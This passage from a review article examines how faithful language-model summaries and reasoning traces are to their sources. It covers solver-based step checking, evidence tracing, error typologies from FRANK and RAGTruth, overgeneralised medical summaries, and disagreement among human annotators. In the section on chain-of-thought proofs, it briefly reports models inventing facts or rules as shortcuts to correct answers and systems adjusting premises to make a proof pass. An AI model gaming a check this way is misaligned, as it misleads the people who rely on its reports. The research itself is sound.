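5. Take the second goal. The source states that Charlie lives with his parent Bob. The second goal is proved.
6. Both requirements hold, and the rule confirms the claim, so the claim is proved.

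LAMBADA itself would have stopped at step 3 and returned "unknown", because it can use only the rules in the prompt. It also handles only "if P then Q" rules, and Kazemi and colleagues tested it on artificial puzzles with rules like "Rough, cold people are blue".

On the hardest puzzles in one set, LAMBADA was 44% more accurate, in relative terms, than the same model prompted to write out its reasoning in the ordinary way, and 56% more accurate than an earlier version of selection and inference. The earlier method also needed 11.8 times as many calls to the model. It works forwards, and it failed partly because it repeated inferences. When it missed an existing proof, its five inferences were all different only 29% of the time.

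A model can reach the correct answer through an invalid proof. Kazemi and colleagues took 50 puzzles that the ordinary prompting method had answered correctly and checked its proofs by hand. Only 28% of the proofs were correct, and 48% of the examples contained made-up facts or rules, most of which gave a shortcut to the right answer. The problem persisted in later models. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a test on olympiad-level mathematics in which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8%.

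### Handing the steps to a solver

In the three early designs, a language model still judges whether each step follows. Current systems often give that job to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. To check a step, the system gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If they can't all be true, the conclusion follows.

*CPUNeSy* (2026) traces the approach to three systems from 2023, Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, in which a language model translates a problem into logic and a solver does the reasoning. VeriCoT instead lets a language model reason in English and checks the trace afterwards. It translates each step into a formula and uses a solver to check whether the formula follows from or contradicts what is already established. If it does neither, a language model proposes extra premises, labelled as coming from the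 source or from common sense, and the solver checks again. A step that still has no proof counts as ungrounded.

The labels show a reader which premises belong to S and which to B in the formal criterion. But the system chooses B while writing the proof, looking for whatever premise would make the proof work. Feng and colleagues point out that the system could list "the sky is purple" as a premise, so they add an LLM judge to screen the premises.

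VeriCoT was tested on reasoning traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions with research abstracts as the source (BioASQ), and questions about tax law (SARA). The last column below is derived from the published figures.

| Dataset | Traces that passed | Correct answers among traces that passed | Correct answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
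| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Passing the check is a strong sign of a correct answer on the puzzles but a weak one on the biomedical questions, which are closest to ordinary document work. Many correct answers also fail the check. About 56% of correct answers on the puzzles had a trace that passed, compared with about a quarter on the biomedical questions and about one in six on tax law.

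Feng and colleagues also returned the solver's complaints to the model and let it revise. Pass rates rose by 8 to 15 points, but accuracy changed by less than 2 points in either direction. The revisions may have repaired bad reasoning behind answers that were already right, or they may only have made the reasoning easier to formalise. (The same signal can serve as a training reward, a use that belongs with the question of whether more reasoning makes outputs more faithful.)

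*NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) combines the two meanings of "faithful". Its method translates the source facts and each reasoning step into simple logical statements, then estimates which facts the model relied on when it wrote each step. A solver and an LLM judge together decide whether the whole source supports the step, and whether the facts the model relied on support it. A step can pass the first test and fail the second if the source supports it but the model got it from somewhere else.

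NSF-CoT consistently outperformed causal mediation, perturbation probes and behavioural monitoring on three question-answering datasets. Those methods mostly test whether a trace reflects the model's actual process, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether NSF-CoT is better than a good LLM judge at deciding what a source supports. Because NSF-CoT's verdict depends partly on a language model, passing the check does not always amount to a proof.

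Other systems differ in when they check steps or how they respond when a step fails. *LogicTrack* (2026) checks each step while the model is still reasoning, so later steps build only on verified ones. *SymDiag* (2026) diagnoses each step that fails.

### Valid proofs of a misreading

A solver can prove that one formula follows from others, but not that the formulas mean what the sentences mean. Suppose the benefits rule had been that a child qualifies *only if* they are under 21 and live with their parent. Charlie would then meet two necessary conditions but might still fail a third. If the translating model leaves out "only", it produces the same formula as before, and the solver proves that Charlie qualifies. The formula is well formed and contradicts nothing, and every step of the proof is valid. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this limit in VeriCoT, which can prove that the formalised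 reasoning follows from its premises but can't guarantee that the original reasoning or the premises are correct.

Their own worked example contains a small slip of this kind. They write that the solver would have reported a contradiction if the model had claimed Charlie was "at most 15" in 2023. It would actually have reported the claim as unproved, because the formula for the age rule sets an upper limit of 18 but no lower limit, so Charlie could be 10. Anyone reading the English knows that a person born in 2005 was 17 or 18 in 2023, but capturing that takes a second formula for the lower limit.

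*NeuroSTAR* (2026) measured how often translation fails on a narrower task, turning written specifications into a logic of events over time. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on the two strictest sets of examples, but the researchers had first removed 48.43% of the benchmark data after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies in it. The articles and contracts that people ask a model to summarise aren't filtered this way.

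For documents, the nearest figures come from VeriCoT. Its LLM judge compared each premise labelled as coming from the source with the source, and accepted 96.4% on the puzzles, 93.5% on tax law and 87.3% on the biomedical abstracts. At the 87.3% rate, if errors are independent, a proof that rests on three such premises has all three right about 67% of the time. These figures cover only the English wording of the premises and exclude mistakes in translating them into formulas.

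Some translation errors are easy to catch because the solver rejects the formula. According to *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025), the two most common were an unexpected symbol and a relation that connects different numbers of things in different formulas, as when "lives with" links two people in one formula and three in another. The system can then ask for a new translation, as LogicTrack does. The solver accepts a well-formed formula even if it misreads the source text, so researchers have tried several ways to detect these misreadings.

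The most common way to check a translation is to translate more than once and compare the results. SymDiag translates each step in two ways, one of which first restates the step in stricter English, and flags steps where the results are incompatible. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) repeatedly translates the requirements for medical devices and finds that disagreement between the versions exposes ambiguity in the text. Agreement is weaker evidence that a translation is correct, because a model may misread "only if" the same way every time.

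Another approach is to finalize the translation before the proof begins, so that a model can't adjust the premises to make the proof work. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) uses a two-stage set-up of this kind. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) addresses the translation itself, training models to write formulas that stay close to the input and are not trivially true. It cites evidence that solvers help when the premises are explicit in the text and can hurt when the translation misrepresents the text.

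*FaithformBench* (2026) extends faithful translation to invalid reasoning steps, which the translator must also preserve. If the translator silently corrects a bad step, the solver accepts reasoning that the model never wrote.

Human review is most practical when one text serves many answers. *VERAFI* (2025) describes how Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks product turns written policies into formal rules, each with a plain-language version. A reviewer can compare those versions with the policy once, and the checked rules then apply to every later answer. For a news article that one person summarises once, the same review would take longer than reading the article.

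Solvers have not been the most accurate option either. The 2025 robustness study found that models reasoning in plain English gave more correct answers than the solver-based methods it tested. *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains* (2025) tested both approaches on deduction steps that people had marked as sound or unsound. Language models spotted the unsound steps fairly well, while symbolic methods under-performed. The paper still argues for transparent methods, which is reasonable where someone has to audit the result. For documents, though, much of the difficulty is in reading the source correctly, and a solver can't help with that. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, also warn that coherent deductions from distorted material can yield a wrong answer.

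### Tracing a claim through intermediate texts

A model that summarises a book may first summarise short passages, then summarise those summaries, and so on until one page remains. Errors can enter at any level. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method for finding the level where an error entered, working entirely in ordinary language without translating the text into logic.

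VeriTrail starts from one claim in the final text and looks at the texts that the model used to write it. A language model lists the numbers of the sentences that bear on the claim, and the program discards any number that doesn't exist. Creswell and Shanahan used the same safeguard against invented evidence. The language model then decides whether the evidence fully supports the claim. Next, VeriTrail moves back a step, to the texts that those texts came from, and repeats the check until it reaches the source or has failed to find support a set number of times in a row.

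If a section summary supports the claim but the passages behind it do not, the error probably entered when the model wrote the section summary. If every level supports the claim, a person can follow the selected sentences back to the source text. The evidence at any level may come from several texts. Metropolitansky and Larson's example is a claim that a company acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. It takes three texts together to support this claim, because one mentions the first purchase, another the second, and a third the strategy.

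VeriTrail checks the original claim again at each level, so small doubts do not build up along the trail as they do in a chain of plausible inferences. Its standard is fairly strict, because a claim passes only if a careful reader would naturally infer it from the source without external knowledge. "The trial was in England" would therefore fail for a report that mentions only Leeds and Hull.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers to questions about 1,479 news articles. People had labelled each claim as faithful or not. VeriTrail and the retrieval method in the table both ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The retrieval method gives the model the 15 source passages most similar to the claim, while the methods in the last two rows put the whole source, or as much as fits, into one prompt. The overall score (macro F1) gives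 equal weight to the faithful and unfaithful classes.

| Method | Overall score (books / news) | Unfaithful claims caught (books / news) | Share of flags that were right (books / news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one failure | 74.0 / 76.6 | 86.5% / 89.8% | 44.1% / 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three | 84.5 / 79.5 | 70.8% / 55.9% | 75.6% / 84.5% |
| Retrieval | 69.6 / 75.1 | 69.8% / 57.5% | 39.6% / 66.4% |
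| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole source | 61.1 / 49.8 | 31.2% / 70.1% | 33.7% / 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole source | 60.7 / 62.9 | 17.7% / 29.1% | 68.0% / 60.7% |

The three-failure setting has the best overall scores. It catches about as many unfaithful claims as simple retrieval but raises fewer false alarms. Stopping after one failure catches nearly nine in ten unfaithful claims, but about half of its flags are wrong. A law firm might accept that many false alarms, while someone skimming book summaries probably would not.

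The human labels cover only the final claims, so these figures measure how well VeriTrail detects an error, not how often it correctly identifies the stage where the error occurred. The trail also shows one way the claim could have come from the source, which may not be how the model produced it.

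## How misread source facts become errors

Proofs and evidence trails can show that a claim lacks support, but not why the model wrote it. Li and colleagues attributed most intrinsic errors, which are claims that contradict the source, to misunderstanding the facts in the source. They held that understanding those facts correctly takes reasoning.

They gave no data for this claim. They do cite Maynez and colleagues, who found that summarisation models made intrinsic errors far more often than the people who wrote the summaries they were trained on. So the models were adding errors of their own. But the same gap could appear if the models read the articles correctly and made the errors while writing.

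### What became of the proposed remedies

One of the three remedies Li and colleagues proposed was better numerical reasoning, because models of the time split numerals into fragments like any other text, which made numerical errors more likely. Models have since become far better at arithmetic, largely because developers trained them on worked solutions and let them run code. Better arithmetic helps when a claim has to be calculated, as with the recovery rates in the drug trial, but it helps less when the right number is already in the source and the model attaches it to the wrong thing.

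Another was grounded representation, which means training a model on images as well as text so that it connects words with the things they describe. Image input is now a standard feature of large models, but developers added it mainly so that models could work with pictures. Li and colleagues cited evidence that visual information improves performance on core language tasks. That doesn't necessarily make summaries more faithful, and pictures seem unlikely to help a model avoid confusing two dates in an article.

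They also suggested causal inference as a possible fundamental solution, arguing that language models predict from correlations and so may fail on rare or unfamiliar inputs. Causal inference has not become a standard part of language models, which still learn mainly by predicting text and from feedback on their answers.

### One passage, five misreadings

Li and colleagues took their list of error types from Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. FRANK is a collection of 2,250 machine-written summaries in which people marked each error and its type. The main example is the Ebola passage that Ji and colleagues also used. In full, it contains these facts:

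1. The FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019.
2. The initial outbreak was in 2014, five years earlier.
3. Making the vaccine took three steps, in this order: sequencing Ebola's DNA, finding candidate vaccines and completing successful trials.
4. Scientists say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although trials have started.

(Ebola's genome is actually RNA, but a faithful summary would repeat the mistake.)

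To trace a claim backwards, a checker finds the fact that resembles it most and compares the two part by part.

| Error type | Summary | Source | Where the trace fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019 | The FDA approved it | The agency, vaccine and year match fact 1, but the action does not |
| Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 | The approval was for Ebola | Everything matches fact 1 except the vaccine, and fact 4 says the COVID-19 vaccine isn't ready |
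| Circumstance | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014 | The approval was in 2019 | Only the year fails, and it comes from fact 2 |
| Coreference | The first Ebola vaccine won approval in 2019. They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year | Scientists say so | The trace can't start, because "they" refers to nobody |
| Link | Scientists have to show successful trials, then sequence the DNA | Sequencing comes first | Both steps are in fact 3, but in the opposite order |

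The circumstance error is the clearest candidate for a misreading. The passage gives 2014 as the year of a different event, so a model could have mixed up the dates. In the version from Ji and colleagues, the summary gives the year as 2021, which appears nowhere in the passage. That summary contradicts the same fact, but its error can't come from mixing up the passage's dates.

The coreference error hardly looks like a misreading, because the model seems to have dropped only the noun that "they" refers to and kept the fact. If a reader guesses that "they" means scientists, the source supports the claim.

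A checker can easily miss the link error. If the checker splits the sentence into two claims, that scientists have to show successful trials and that they have to sequence the DNA, both claims pass. To catch the error, the checker also has to test the order of the steps as a separate claim.

### Number, negation and time

FRANK has no separate types for wrong numbers or dropped negations, but later collections contain many such errors. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 17,790 responses from six 2023 models, in which annotators marked every span that the source contradicted or didn't support. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, summarised news, and described restaurants and bars from a data table and customer reviews.

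One question was how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to the source, 3D scans are best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model advised booking between 20 and 32 weeks "for the best pictures". Both numbers are in the source, so a checker will catch the error only by asking what the range applies to.

The same thing happens in *LongNovel* (2026), a set of summaries of Chinese and English novels for testing whether models can spot errors. In one Chinese novel, the emperor leads 40,000 soldiers to put down a rebellion. In the summary, he leads 70,000, which is the size of an army that had already left for a different war. DeepSeek-V4, acting as an LLM judge, gave the summary full marks and reported no errors. The task was to work out which army each number described, so arithmetic would not have helped.

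Negation errors can be very simple. One restaurant's data had the value "false" for reservations, but a model wrote that the restaurant takes them. This is a predicate error in the FRANK typology, like writing "rejected" where the source has "approved".

A checker can catch a wrong date by comparing it with a single sentence of the source, but to catch a wrong order it has to compare two events, which may be chapters apart in a novel. *LongNovel* has a separate category for wrong order. It also includes a summary in which Su Qin kneels at his master's grave for three thousand years. In the book, an unnamed narrator does the kneeling, and Su Qin first appears in a later chapter. To catch this error, a checker has to keep track of who "I" refers to across chapters.

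### Conclusions broader than the study

Errors of scope are harder to judge, because every detail in a claim may be right while the claim covers too many people, too long a period or too many situations. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such errors in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals.

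They counted three changes as broadening a conclusion:

- A statement about particular people or quantities becomes a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

The table shows how often summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion of this kind when the abstract had none. The "accuracy" prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

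| Model | Plain request | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

These figures slightly understate the tendency to broaden conclusions. Twenty of the 100 abstracts already had a broad conclusion, and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the other 80. With the plain request, only 2% to 5% of summaries narrowed a broad conclusion.

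Asking for accuracy made most models worse, and across the abstracts it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the request might work like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this.

Medical experts summarising the same research did better. Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. Experts writing for doctors are also a demanding standard, and other writers, such as university press officers, might have done worse.

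One of the published examples of an error is a summary stating that bariatric surgery "is associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, where the abstract has "was associated". Few readers would feel misled by that, and NIST's 2009 rules would have ignored the change of tense. So the table doesn't show how often summaries were false, or even how often an ordinary checker would call them unfaithful.

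Other examples are clearly worse. A trial concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, improved blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes at two weekly doses, compared with placebo, over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving control in this group. A checker can trace the claim of effectiveness back to the trial's conclusion, but only for those doses and that period, which the model left out. The model also added a claim about safety, which the conclusion doesn't mention, and these changes could affect a doctor's decisions.

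Whether a generic follows from a study also depends on how people read the generic. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". They warn that generics invite overgeneralisation when audiences interpret them differently. A specialist may read "in the patients studied" into the statin sentence when a patient does not. This is a practical reason to use the definition by Korman and colleagues, which makes entailment relative to a group of readers.

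### How often each type occurs

For older summarisers, the most common error types depended on the dataset. In FRANK, 43% of the CNN/DM summaries had at least one error, most often a wrong entity or a coreference error. Of the XSum summaries, 92% had at least one error, most often information from outside the article or a wrong entity. XSum summaries are single sentences, so they can't have errors in the links between sentences. The annotators agreed only moderately on which type an error belonged to, so small differences between types mean little. Maynez and colleagues had found a similar pattern in XSum, with far more additions than misused facts.

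In *RAGTruth*, 43.1% of responses had at least one error. The rate was 68.6% for descriptions of businesses and about 30% for both question answering and news summaries. Additions again clearly outnumbered contradictions, especially in question answering. In typical additions, a response said a bar's happy hour ran "from 4 pm to 7 pm" when a review had only called the happy hour amazing, or said a restaurant offered delivery when its data mentioned only takeout. Error rates also differed widely between models. By the published counts, GPT-4 made errors in about 14% of its responses and Mistral 7B in about 66%.

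The most common change of scope that Peters and Chin-Yee counted was turning a narrower claim into a generic. With the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo did this in 51 of 200 abstracts, changed the past tense to the present in 41 and turned a description into a recommendation in 5.

*LongNovel* is newer but can't show how often errors occur naturally, because its designers balanced the error types. Some of its summaries come straight from models. Others are human summaries that models rewrote to add errors of eight types. People then revised the test set.

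The collection is more useful for showing which errors current models overlook. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025, caught 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the events in the wrong order. Wrong causes were also among the hardest errors for the tested models to catch. If this carries over to writing, models have improved much more on numbers than on causes, two of the weaknesses Li and colleagues identified in 2022. But a planted wrong number may be easier to spot than a natural mistake, and catching an error in someone else's summary is a different task from avoiding one while writing.

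### Is "misunderstanding" the right explanation?

*ERA* (2026) describes a change in why systems that look up documents before answering are thought to fail. The main explanation used to be that they failed to find the right documents, and now it is "unused or misused retrieval". According to *EvidentialRAG* (2026), a model that has the relevant evidence may ignore it, distort it or overgeneralise from it. Of these three errors, only distortion is clearly what Li and colleagues meant by misunderstanding.

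The best evidence that models misunderstand their sources comes from *RAGTruth*. Some fields in its business data had the value "null", meaning that nobody had supplied the information. Models often read this as "no" and wrote, for instance, that a restaurant had no outdoor seating when that field was null. This mistake accounts for 1,642 of the 14,289 errors in the collection. For GPT-4, it accounts for 209 of the 354 errors in business descriptions and about 43% of its errors across all tasks. Because the mistake is so regular, it looks like a misreading of the source rather than a slip in the writing.

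However, Niu and colleagues classify these errors as additions, since the source doesn't indicate whether there is outdoor seating. They do the same with a summary of an article about a couple who divorced in 1968. The article reports that the woman had no contact with the band's surviving members until the 2006 premiere of a Beatles show, but in the summary the couple reconcile and attend the premiere together. They are evidently John and Cynthia Lennon, and he died in 1980. The model apparently mistook her reunion with the band for one with her ex-husband. Misunderstanding can therefore cause extrinsic errors too, so the link Li and colleagues drew between cause and error type doesn't always hold.

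FRANK offers some indirect support for their view. BERTSum and BART, two summarisers pretrained on large amounts of general text, made errors in 23% and 27% of their CNN/DM summaries, while two systems without pretraining made errors in 62% and 74%. The improvement was mainly in predicates, entities and circumstances. Coreference and links between statements remained difficult. This is roughly what one would expect if knowing more about language helps a model understand single sentences before it helps with the connections between them.

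But another older system, also without that preparation, did about as well, with errors in 26% of summaries. It could copy words directly from the article, and often copied whole sentences. Copying takes no understanding, so a low error rate doesn't show that a model has understood its source. On XSum, where summaries have to rephrase the article, the same kind of system made errors in more than 96%. This may be because rephrasing requires understanding, as Li and colleagues could argue, or because XSum's human-written summaries also contain a lot of unsupported material. The comparison can't separate the two causes.

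Models trained on summaries that contain facts missing from the source learn to add such facts. Li and colleagues accept this as a main cause of extrinsic errors. It explains much less about intrinsic errors, because the human-written XSum summaries seldom contained them. It is also less likely to explain errors in current models, which learn from far more than one news dataset.

**Errors that build on each other.** During training, a summariser usually predicts each word from the correct previous words. In use, it predicts from the words it has already written, so one bad choice can lead to others. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 machine translation study by Wang and Sennrich, who trained models on whole candidate translations to remove this mismatch and found substantially fewer hallucinations. Because they changed the training method and not the models' knowledge of the source, this is good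 evidence that some errors arise during writing. Niu and colleagues also found that errors cluster towards the end of answers and news summaries. This could be because earlier errors lead to later ones, but it could equally be because models run out of relevant material and begin to pad.

**Memory.** What a model learned in training may override the text, and experiments can test this directly by making the two conflict. In ordinary outputs, the error is a clue to its origin. The 70,000 soldiers came from elsewhere in the novel, which suggests a mix-up, while a correct fact that the source never mentions probably came from memory. Annotators marked 13.5% of the errors in *RAGTruth* as possibly true, but this is at best a rough guide to how many came from memory, since memory also supplies false details and a lucky guess can be true.

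**Long inputs.** A model might lose details in a long source. In the *RAGTruth* news summaries, errors per summary averaged 0.29 for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest. Niu and colleagues suggest that longer articles are harder to understand. But their prompt capped each summary at a quarter of the article's length or 200 words, whichever was shorter, so longer articles also got longer summaries. The cap for the longest third was at least 1.6 times the cap for the shortest, which could account for the whole increase in errors. For question answering and business descriptions, the error count barely changed with the length of the source.

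The *LongNovel* results on length are mixed too. The inputs ranged from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the score averages a judge's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries. From the shortest inputs to the longest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75.5% to 67% and GPT-5.2 from 78.5% to 74%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 78.5% to 83%. With only 100 summaries at the longest length, these changes could be due to chance. Longer inputs may make misreading more likely, but it also happened with the ultrasound passages, which were short.

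Overgeneralisation looks more like a habit of style than a misunderstanding of the source. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, and that models learn to supply them, though they don't test this directly. They found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7. Temperature changes how a model picks each word after it has processed the abstract, so a model that writes a careful conclusion at one setting and a broad one at another has probably not misread the study.

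A model can even be given the correct reading and still mark it as an error. In an example from *LongNovel*, a small model, GLM-4-9B, checked a faithful summary of *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*. It flagged the words "striking Alec with her glove" as an error and proposed the same words as the correction. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) allows for both this kind of failure and misreading. It lists a model's inability to stay consistent as a source of intrinsic errors and includes misinterpreted details among those errors.

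Misunderstanding is therefore a good explanation for some errors, particularly those that attach a real detail of the source to the wrong person, event or date. Li and colleagues give no count to support the word "most" in their claim. One way to get a count would be to question a model about each fact it gets wrong. If a model writes that the emperor took 70,000 soldiers, but answers "40,000" when asked directly with the same source text, it could read the fact and the error arose in the writing. If it answers "70,000" again, misreading is the more likely cause, provided the prompt leaves out the model's summary so that it can't repeat the figure from there. Neither FRANK nor *RAGTruth* includes such a test.

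## Where human judges disagree about inferences

People produced all the error counts so far by comparing outputs with their sources, and researchers check automatic scores against the same kind of human labels. Annotators agree closely when they have an answer key. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators followed a fixed protocol to check answers from 17 models against verified answers. Their Cohen's kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

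There is no reference answer for whether an inferred claim is faithful to its source. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, asked professional linguists which of 770 sentences from meeting summaries were ambiguous, meaning that reasonable readings lead to opposite verdicts on the sentence's faithfulness. The linguists' agreement was only about 0.40 (kappa) before two experts reviewed their answers. After the review, 131 sentences (17%) were labelled ambiguous, 29% of them because the summary left some reasoning unstated.

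### Conclusions that a conversation only suggests

People who know each other leave out what they both already know. The philosopher Paul Grice described a norm of conversation that speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. A model summarising their conversation has to leave the gaps or guess what belongs in them. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton (2024) call such a guess a circumstantial inference, a conclusion that the conversation suggests but gives no direct evidence for.

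They studied summaries of everyday dialogues by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model. Two linguists marked every span that misrepresented the dialogue or lacked evidence in it. Their markings overlapped by 67%, where 100% means identical markings. One of the researchers then sorted the errors into types, and did the same for BART, an older summariser.

About 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and Alpaca were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% of BART's. Someone who accepts these inferences would count over a third fewer errors for the newer models but almost as many for BART, which changes how the old and new models compare. Only one person sorted the errors, so nobody knows how well two people would agree on what counts as circumstantial.

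Ramprasad and colleagues think such inferences may be reasonable in casual conversation but not in medicine, where a model might conclude from talk about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes. That seems right as advice about harm, but it doesn't settle whether the inference is faithful, because higher stakes don't weaken the evidence for it.

### FaithBench's middle categories

In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues gave disputed content its own labels. The dataset contains 660 summaries, written by ten models from the same 66 short passages. To make it hard, they chose passages whose summaries had divided popular hallucination detectors. Eleven annotators, mostly experts on hallucination, marked suspect spans and labelled each one.

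| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable | Not clearly a hallucination, and people may differ | A train was 2 hours 45 minutes late, and the summary has "almost 3 hours" |
| Benign | Clearly a hallucination, but knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept it | The source has "President Biden", and the summary has "Joe Biden" |
| Unwanted | Contradicted by the source, or neither supported, inferable nor factual | People believed the Earth was flat, and the summary has "The Earth was flat" |

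Two or three annotators labelled each summary, which took the worst label given to any of its spans. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works for any number of annotators, was 0.75 for the two clear labels, consistent and unwanted. It was 0.68 when benign content counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable content was also a separate class. The annotators had discussed their disagreements before these figures were calculated. When they worked alone, alpha could be as low as 0.

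The choice of which labels to count changes the results a great deal. If only unwanted content counts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 49% of its summaries and ranks fourth of the ten models. If questionable and benign content count too, the figure is 84% and it ties for seventh. (Both rates would be lower on ordinary passages.)

FaithBench applies its definitions inconsistently even in its published examples. One passage names the director and writers of "Finding Dory" but never calls it a film. The summary calls it a film, and FaithBench labels that addition benign. Another passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases by 22 February 2020, in every province of China and more than two dozen other countries. The summary calls them cases of a disease, and FaithBench labels that addition unwanted because the passage doesn't mention a disease. But the addition is true and would be obvious to almost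 any reader, so by FaithBench's definitions it should be benign.

### A class for outside knowledge

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this inconsistency to guidelines that don't specify how much outside knowledge an annotator may use. The researchers took documents and summaries from FaithBench, discarded the existing labels, and added summaries by newer models, including GPT-5. Two graduate students then labelled the resulting 2,044 sentences.

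Their main innovation is a class called "Out-Dependent". With D for the document, E for knowledge of the world and s for the sentence, a sentence belongs to this class if

D ⊭ s and D ∪ E ⊨ s

The document alone doesn't entail the sentence, but the document and world knowledge together do. E has the same role as B in the formal criterion, except that it has no limit. Annotators could use anything they found through a web search, provided they cited a reliable page.

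About 74% of the sentences were faithful, with 61% restating the document and 13% following from it less directly. Of the rest, 15% were unfaithful, 9% were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguously worded. For GPT-5, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous, so its error rate could be from 6% to 22%, depending on how many of that 16% the evaluator counts as errors.

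However, the definition doesn't require the document to contribute anything, so "Leeds is in England" would be Out-Dependent for the drug trial report, as would any other true statement a model added. The class therefore mixes claims that need one missing premise with claims unrelated to the source. Ding and colleagues also publish no agreement figure, so we don't know whether the sharper definitions made annotators agree more often.

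### Why careful annotators part ways

A single verdict of "unfaithful" can come from a dispute about the source's meaning, about an inference, or about what readers know.

In a news story about golf, the disagreement is over what the source means. Jack Nicklaus hit a hole-in-one, but Camilo Villegas outdid him by hitting two, on a day with five in total, "levelling the record from 2002". In the summary, Villegas stole the show "by scoring two holes-in-one, tying the record". Of the four FaithBench annotators, one labelled this benign and two questionable. Ding and colleagues call it fabricated, because the record was five in one day. They are probably right, but grammatically, "levelling the record" could describe either the day's five holes-in-one or Villegas's two. No rule about inference would help here, because the annotators first have to agree on what the sentence means.

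An annotator can also look too hard for a second meaning. One summary reports Turkey's claim that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "Syrian airspace", but the source has "its airspace". All the FaithBench annotators marked this as unwanted. Ding and colleagues relabelled it as ambiguous because of the word "its". But Turkey would have had little reason to warn a jet to leave Syria's airspace, so the original label seems better.

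In other cases, judges agree on what the words mean but disagree about what follows from them. In a dialogue used by Ramprasad and colleagues, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton "their daughter". It is natural to read this as a child asking a parent for a game, but people also call their partners "honey", as a man called Greg apparently does in another dialogue from the study, and Peyton can be a boy's name. An annotator who asks what is most likely true might accept "child" but hesitate over "daughter", while one who asks what is definitely true would reject both.

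The third dispute comes from differences in background knowledge. According to another part of the same golf story, Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and had six by 1986. The summary says he won the Masters six times. Judges who know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket will read the summary as a paraphrase, while those who don't will see an unsupported claim. Both are reasoning correctly, and they would agree if the guidelines specified the intended reader, as the definition by Korman and colleagues requires.

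Existing datasets differ in how they label added information, even when it is very common knowledge. FaithBench labels the added "Joe" in "Joe Biden" as benign, but Ramprasad and colleagues count the same addition as an error, even though they told annotators not to mark common knowledge.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give some idea of how common these disputes are. They combined 1,749 claims from 14 test collections, used language models to pick out 344 whose labels looked doubtful, and had two people examine each one. The two initially agreed on only 52.4% of them. A second round found 117 mislabeled claims and 159 ambiguous ones. The main cause of ambiguity was incomplete or indirect wording in the source for 38% of the ambiguous claims, unclear language for 30%, missing knowledge for 20%, and rounding or precision for 10%. Because the search started from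 claims where the models disagreed with the labels, it would have missed any ambiguous claims where they agreed.

### When the whole passes and a part fails

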